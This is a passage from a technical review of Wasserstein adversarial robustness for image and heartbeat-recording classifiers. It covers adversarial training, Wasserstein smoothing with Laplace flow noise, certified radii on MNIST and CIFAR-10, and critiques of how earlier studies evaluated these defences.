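| Patch-distance generator | 70.8 | 63.4 | 71.8 | 52.0 |

The generator raises accuracy by 10 points on one architecture and lowers it by 2 on the other, so its advantage is uncertain. The middle row is more informative because it shows that training on ordinary ℓp attacks is enough to raise accuracy from 0% to over 50%. However, Wang and colleagues don't give the Frank–Wolfe budget for this test, and Frank–Wolfe alone can overstate robustness.

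Several newer methods have names that suggest Wasserstein adversarial training but do not train against Wasserstein-bounded attacks. Sinkhorn Adversarial Training, the method in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), trains on images from a standard attack and uses a Sinkhorn divergence as a loss to pull the network's internal representations of clean and attacked images together. It does not use optimal transport to limit how the attacker may change the pixels.

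Others place the Wasserstein ball around the whole dataset. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* explains that setting p = ∞ in that ball gives the usual limit on each image, and any finite p gives a strictly stronger attacker. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, fine-tuned networks from RobustBench against such an attacker. They extended TRADES, a training method that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The fine-tuning improved distributional robustness and preserved robustness to ordinary attacks, though the gains were smaller for networks that had trained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images. Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2026), in *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization*, also shift the distribution of the data.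 They argue that attacks on individual images may waste budget on images the network already misclassifies. None of this work trains a network to resist attacks that move brightness within an image.

Maini and colleagues trained on a mixture of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, but no published method appears to include the pixel-mass ball in such a mixture. The closest is the penalty in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, which slightly improved robustness under dual projection even though the training used only ℓp attacks.

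The ℓ2-trained network from the same experiments may be about as robust to Wasserstein attacks as a Wasserstein-trained network, with higher clean accuracy. Without the penalty, it has 88.5% clean accuracy and classifies at least 45.8% of images correctly under dual projection at a radius of 0.007 and at least 31.8% at 0.01. The Frank–Wolfe network of Wu and colleagues has 82.6% clean accuracy, and its accuracy under attack falls by about 5 points for each additional 0.001 of radius between 0.001 and 0.005. If that trend continued, it would reach about 47% at 0.007 and 32% at 0.01.

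Ordinary ℓ2 adversarial training may give about as much Wasserstein robustness on CIFAR-10 as Wasserstein adversarial training does, with 6 points more clean accuracy. But this comparison relies on an extrapolation, the two experiments may have used different numbers of attack steps, and there appears to be no published test of both networks under the same attack.

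## Certified defences and Wasserstein smoothing

A better attack can lower the accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier, as happened to the 2019 networks. A certified defence instead proves that no image within some distance of a given image changes the classifier's answer. This distance is called the certified radius, and the guarantee covers all attacks within it, including future ones. For the Wasserstein ball, one of the most common proof techniques fails at the first step, and the methods that avoid this problem have so far certified only small radii.

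### Why pixel intervals fail

Many certification methods pass intervals through a network, starting with the range of values each pixel can take and computing the range of every unit, layer by layer, up to the output scores. If the lowest possible score of the true label exceeds the highest possible score of every other label, no allowed image can fool the network. The ranges matter most at the ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit whose input cannot change sign acts as a linear function, which is easy to bound.

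Wong and colleagues pointed out that a small amount of transport can empty any single pixel into its neighbours or fill it from them. In a mid-grey CIFAR-10 photograph at a radius of 0.005, the attacker has 7.68 units of transport, and emptying or filling one value takes 0.5. Each of the 3,072 values can therefore reach 0 or 1, so the interval bounding it runs from 0 to 1. Together these intervals admit every possible image, and no useful classifier gives the same answer to all of them. The attacker can empty only 15 values at once, but the intervals bound each value separately and do not capture that limit. For this photograph, the intervals already admit every image at a radius of 0.00033.

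Before meeting this obstacle, Wong and colleagues had worked out how the Wasserstein ball would fit into an earlier family of certificates, those behind the ℓ∞-certified networks that they attacked. These certificates need the largest value of a linear function over the ball,

$$\max_{z\in\mathcal B(x,\varepsilon)} y^\top z,$$

where the vector $y$ comes from the network's weights. This is the projection problem with a linear objective in place of the squared distance. With the same entropy term, the multiplier $\beta_j$ takes the fixed value $y_j/\gamma$, so the Lambert W step disappears and only the row step and the Newton step in $\psi$ remain. They called the result the conjugate Sinkhorn iteration. It solves the same softened linear problem as the Frank–Wolfe oracle that Wu and colleagues published a year later, except that Wu and colleagues replaced the Newton step with bisection.

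A certificate needs an upper bound on the maximum, but the entropic plan gives a value slightly below the maximum. Substituting the multiplier from the iteration, $\lambda=\gamma\psi$, into the exact dual of the Frank–Wolfe problem, with the signs reversed, gives a valid upper bound even if the iteration stopped early.

The interval problem is narrower than Wong and colleagues suggested when they called it a fundamental obstacle. The first ReLU layer receives weighted sums of pixels, and the linear problem can bound each sum directly. Suppose a neuron adds up a mid-grey 4×4 patch, whose sum is 8, and the attacker has a transport budget of 1. Mass has to travel at least one pixel to enter or leave the patch, so the sum stays between 7 and 9. Pixel intervals would allow anything from 0 to 16.

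### Describing a change as flows

*Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) describes a change to an image by the mass that crosses each boundary between adjacent pixels, which turns the Wasserstein ball into something close to an ℓ1 ball. Its method does not use intervals.

In a single row of pixels, cumulative sums give these flows. Let $F_i$ be the net mass that crosses from pixel $i$ to pixel $i+1$ when the row $x$ becomes $z$. Whatever the first $i$ pixels have lost must have crossed that boundary, so

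$$F_i=(x_1+\dots+x_i)-(z_1+\dots+z_i).$$

For the six-pixel row with a white left half, scaled to a mass of 1, the flows are as follows.

| Change | Boundary 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by one place | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Turn all pixels grey | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1.5 |

The sums are the Wasserstein distances, 1 and 1.5. Flows can also serve as coordinates, with each row described by the flows that create it from a reference row that holds all its mass in the first pixel. The original row has coordinates $(2/3,1/3,0,0,0)$ and the shifted one has $(1,2/3,1/3,0,0)$. Their ℓ1 distance is again 1, so in these coordinates a Wasserstein ball is an ℓ1 ball.

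An image has vertical boundaries as well, and the flows are no longer unique. Sending 0.1 of the mass round a 2×2 square of pixels leaves the image unchanged, although the flows add up to 0.4. The distance is therefore the smallest total among all flows that turn one image into the other:

$$W_1(x,z)=\min_{F\,:\,z=\Delta(x,F)}\|F\|_1,$$

where $\Delta(x,F)$ adds each pixel's inflow to its value and subtracts its outflow. As in the flow-based attack, distance here means horizontal plus vertical steps (the city-block distance). Levine and Feizi took the identity from a 2007 result by Ling and Okada and simplified the form.

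### Laplace noise and a majority vote

The defence is a form of randomised smoothing, which puts no conditions on the network's internals. The defender runs an ordinary network (the base classifier) on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most frequent answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used this method with Gaussian noise to certify 49% accuracy on ImageNet against ℓ2 changes of length up to 0.5. Levine and Feizi instead add the noise to the flows. For every boundary, they draw an independent random number from a Laplace distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ and move that much mass across it.

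The proof compares the noisy copies of $x$ with those of an attacked image $z$. Let $F$ be the smallest flow from $x$ to $z$, with total size $R$. Applying noise to $z$ is the same as applying that noise plus $F$ to $x$. The Laplace density is proportional to $e^{-\sqrt2|t|/\sigma}$, so shifting it by $F_i$ changes its value at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\sqrt2|F_i|/\sigma}$. Multiplying over all boundaries $i$ gives $e^{\sqrt2R/\sigma}$, so the probability of each base classifier answer changes by at most this factor.

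Suppose the leading label has probability $p$ on noisy copies of $x$, and the runner-up has probability $q$. The attack can divide $p$ by $e^{\sqrt2R/\sigma}$ and multiply $q$ by the same factor, which gives the theorem: if

$$p\ge e^{2\sqrt2R/\sigma}\,q,$$

then the leading label stays at least level with every other label on all images within distance $R$. Since $q$ cannot exceed $1-p$, a lower bound on $p$ is enough.

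City-block distance is never more than $\sqrt2$ times the straight-line distance that Wong and colleagues use, so dividing the radius by $\sqrt2$ makes the certificate valid for their ball:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{4}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For $\sigma=0.01$ and $p=0.95$, the radius is $0.0025\times\ln19\approx0.0074$. The certificate also holds for a transport cost with $p=2$ when the limit applies to the total cost, because that ball lies inside the ball for $p=1$.

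Levine and Feizi's defence adds random flows directly to the image. The flows between two images are needed only in the proof, so using the defence doesn't require computing them. Noisy copies can have negative pixel values, but their total mass never changes, because every flow leaves one pixel and enters another. For colour images, the defence adds separate noise to each channel.

### Certified radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10

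Levine and Feizi trained the base classifiers on noisy images, using the same architectures as Wong and colleagues. Following the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues, they used 1,000 noisy copies of each test image to guess the leading label and 10,000 more to estimate a lower bound on $p$. Each certificate holds with 95% confidence. The median certified radius in the tables is the largest radius at which at least half of the test images have a certificate for the correct label.

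The MNIST baseline adds Laplace noise to each pixel. This also gives a Wasserstein certificate, because every Wasserstein ball lies inside an ℓ1 ball of twice the radius.

| $\sigma$ | Flow noise, accuracy (%) | Flow noise, median radius | Pixel noise, accuracy (%) | Pixel noise, median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.7 | 0.0101 | 98.9 | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 98.0 | 0.0132 | 97.4 | 0.0053 |
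| 0.02 | 94.0 | 0.0095 | 91.1 | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.2 | 0 | 61.4 | 0 |

Flow noise reaches 0.0132 at best and pixel noise 0.0062. More noise increases the radius for a given $p$, but it also makes the base classifier less reliable, so the median rises and then falls. CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern at much smaller radii:

| $\sigma$ | Accuracy (%) | Median radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 87.0 | 0.000101 |
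| 0.0001 | 83.4 | 0.000179 |
| 0.0002 | 77.6 | 0.000223 |
| 0.0005 | 68.8 | 0.000209 |
| 0.001 | 61.7 | 0.000127 |

At the best setting, smoothing costs about one point of clean accuracy on MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10, relative to the ordinary networks.

The best certified radii for MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ by a factor of 59, but as with the attacks, most of the difference comes from normalising by brightness. The MNIST radius allows 1.32 units of movement in a digit with a mass of 100. The CIFAR-10 radius allows 0.34 units in a mid-grey photograph, which is not enough to move all the mass out of one colour channel of a single pixel. The CIFAR-10 radius is still 44 times the budget that the ℓ∞ certificate of 2/255 covers on the same photograph.

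The number of samples is one reason the published radii are smaller than they need to be. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies give the same label, the bound on $p$ is only 0.9997, and the radius cannot exceed $2.03\,\sigma$. At $\sigma=0.005$ on MNIST this cap is 0.0101, which equals the median in the table. The median at the smallest noise level on CIFAR-10 also equals its cap. For at least half of the images in those two rows, the sample size, not the network, limited the certificate.

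The other is the formula. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) gives the tight radius for Laplace noise under the ℓ1 norm, a bound due to Teng and others. Carried over to flows and divided by $\sqrt2$, it becomes

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}.$$

At $\sigma=0.01$ and $p=0.95$ this gives 0.0115 instead of 0.0074. Putting the value of $p$ implied by each published median into the tight formula raises the best MNIST median from 0.0132 to about 0.023 and the best CIFAR-10 median from 0.000223 to about 0.00038. Neither gain requires retraining or new samples.

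### Why flow noise does less damage

At equal $p$, the formulas alone give a flow-noise radius 1.41 times the pixel-noise radius. The measured ratio on MNIST is larger, about 2.1, because the base classifier is more accurate under flow noise. At $\sigma=0.01$, it correctly labels 95.0% of single noisy digits under flow noise, compared with 89.3% under pixel noise.

Levine and Feizi explain this with the total brightness of a $k\times k$ patch, which a network might use to detect whether a stroke passes through the patch. Pixel noise adds $k^2$ independent errors to the total, giving it a variance of $k^2\sigma^2$. With flow noise, flows between pixels inside the patch cancel, so only the $4k$ flows across its edge change the total, and the variance is $4k\sigma^2$.

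Flow noise changes single pixels more than pixel noise does, but it changes large patches less. A single pixel has four boundaries, so its noise has a standard deviation of $2\sigma$ under flow noise, compared with $\sigma$ under pixel noise. For the total brightness of a 4×4 patch, the two standard deviations are equal. For a 14×14 patch in the middle of a digit image, they are $7.5\,\sigma$ under flow noise and $14\,\sigma$ under pixel noise. Flow noise doesn't change the total brightness of the whole image.

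For a digit with a mass of 100, noise with $\sigma=0.01$ amounts to one unit of brightness per pixel boundary, so a typical pixel changes by about twice the difference between black and white. A network that still classifies 95% of such digits correctly must rely on regions rather than individual pixels.

### The hundredfold gap

Levine and Feizi also attacked their smoothed classifiers with the 2019 attack. Counting votes gives no usable gradient, so they used a method by Salman and others that averages the base classifier's softmax outputs over noisy copies, with 128 copies at each step. They then checked each attacked image with the full 10,000 copies.

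On MNIST, the smoothed classifier was more robust to this attack than the ordinary, binarised and ℓ∞-certified networks at every radius. It was more robust than the adversarially trained network at small radii but less robust at large ones. On CIFAR-10, it was more robust than the ordinary network but less robust than the adversarially trained one. The median radius at which the attack succeeded was about a hundred times the median certified radius.

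Part of this gap comes from the weakness of the 2019 attack. Better attacks needed about 30% of its radius on an ordinary MNIST network and 5% on a CIFAR-10 one. If the radius needed to attack smoothed classifiers fell by the same proportions, the gap would shrink to a factor of about 30 on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10, and the tighter Laplace formula would reduce it further to roughly 17 and 3.

The loss might be smaller than that, because exact attacks change a few pixels a lot, and the base classifier has already learned from flow noise to ignore individual pixels. No published work appears to have tested a Wasserstein-smoothed image classifier under an exact attack.

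The test also could not detect vulnerability just beyond the certified radii, because Levine and Feizi kept the original schedule. On MNIST it starts at a radius of 0.3, 23 times the median certificate, so a digit that an attacker could have altered successfully at 0.02 would count as robust up to 0.3. On CIFAR-10 it starts at 0.001, 4.5 times the median certificate.

Other details of the test made the defence look less robust. Levine and Feizi counted every abstention as an error and checked the randomised classifier after every attack step, so a borderline image had many chances to fail. Hu and colleagues note that the evaluation also clipped pixel values after projecting, though this rarely matters with so weak an attack. These effects are probably small compared with the effect of using a weak attack.

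Levine and Feizi suggested closing the gap by training the base classifier on adversarial examples of the smoothed classifier, as Salman and others had done for ℓ2 smoothing. This would be slow, because each attack step needs both a Wasserstein projection and gradients from many noisy copies of the input.

### Smoothing heartbeat recordings

Wang and colleagues, who attacked classifiers of heartbeat recordings in 2023, also tried Wasserstein smoothing as a defence. A recording is one-dimensional, so the flows are unique and the certificate doesn't need the $\sqrt2$ correction.

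They used $\sigma=0.01$ and averaged the network's outputs over 100 noisy copies. The share of recordings with a certificate fell as the radius grew but levelled off above 0.1, which can't be right. Even if all 100 copies agree, the 95% lower bound on $p$ is 0.97, which supports a radius of at most 0.012 at this noise level. A certificate at 0.1 would need $p$ to differ from 1 by less than one part in a trillion. They probably treated the average over 100 copies as the exact probability, so unanimous outputs seemed to justify any radius.

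They also report certified accuracy of 100% at radii below 0.01. The networks they attacked have clean accuracies between 83% and 99.3%, so this figure presumably excludes recordings that the network misclassifies even without an attack.

In a second experiment, with $\sigma=0.1$, Wang and colleagues ran the smoothed classifier on attacked recordings that had fooled the unsmoothed network. Smoothing restored the correct label for some recordings when the attack was small, and the gain levelled off at distances above 0.06. They concluded that the defence has limited value for such data because physicians would struggle to spot changes of that size, judging by the two examples in the paper.

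The experiment doesn't establish how robust the smoothed classifier is. It selects only recordings that fool the original network, which makes the accuracy look low, but it also attacks that network instead of the smoothed one, which makes the accuracy look high. The attack as printed also doesn't require the altered series to keep its original total. Flows can't change the total, so the theorem may not cover every attacked recording.

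### Certifying an existing network

Smoothing certifies a new classifier built around the network and requires thousands of network evaluations per image. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* showed in 2021 how to certify the network itself. The perturbed image's pixels are a linear function of the flows, so the first layer can take flows as its input. If a first-layer unit gives pixels $i$ and $j$ the weights $a_i$ and $a_j$, it gives a flow from $i$ to $j$ the weight $a_j-a_i$. Any existing certifier for ℓ1 balls can then process the altered network, and the ℓ1 radius it certifies is also a Wasserstein radius in city-block distance.

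This removes the obstacle to interval bounds in the first layer. Over an ℓ1 ball of flows with radius $R$, a unit's input changes by at most $R$ times its largest weight difference between neighbouring pixels. A filter with smoothly varying weights therefore has a narrow range, even if individual pixels change a lot.

The ℓ1 ball of flows contains many changes that would make some pixels negative, which don't need to be certified against. The paper's refined version excludes them, which made the radius about 1.6 times larger in an example with a linear classifier. The remaining set is a polytope, a region with flat faces. A certifier that always finds a proof when one exists would then give the exact distance to the nearest adversarial image, but the experiments used only FROWN, which is faster but can miss valid proofs.

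FROWN certified a three-layer fully connected network on 100 MNIST images. The choice of reference image changed the certified radius for individual digits but barely affected the average, so the paper recommends trying several references and keeping the largest radius for each digit. The certified radii were about four times as large as those of a smoothed classifier with similar accuracy (around 98%).

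Some of this advantage may not be real. If the comparison used Levine and Feizi's published radii, which include the division by $\sqrt2$, a factor of 1.4 is only a difference in units, and the tighter Laplace formula would remove up to another factor of about 1.7. The method also scales badly with depth because FROWN's bounds loosen from layer to layer, while a smoothing certificate doesn't depend on the architecture.

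### Other later certificates

*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) replaces Laplace noise with a scheme that randomly splits the interval from 0 to 1 and moves each input value to the middle of the piece it falls in. With a suitable choice of splits, a defender can evaluate every split, so the certificate is exact and needs no confidence level.

Splitting is not straightforward to apply to Wasserstein attacks on images. Laplace noise gives the same distribution of noisy images whichever flows represent the image, but the result of splitting depends on the choice of flows. Two nearly identical images could get quite different flows, which would break the link between ℓ1 and Wasserstein distance. In one dimension the flows are unique, and they lie between 0 and 1 if the reference has all its mass in the first position. The scheme would therefore fit non-negative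 signals that the defender scales to a total of 1.

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, 2022) uses randomised inputs to prove lower bounds on accuracy when the data distribution moves by a limited Wasserstein distance. The guarantee applies to average accuracy rather than to a single image, and it covers changes in colour, brightness and saturation, which the pixel-mass ball excludes.

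Another line of work certifies graph classifiers under a Gromov–Wasserstein threat model, and *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) cites an example. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance compares the distances within each object instead of the positions of its parts, so the distance between an object and a shifted or rotated copy of it is zero. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* proposes a version for images, which would combine its flow certificate with existing certificates for geometric transformations.
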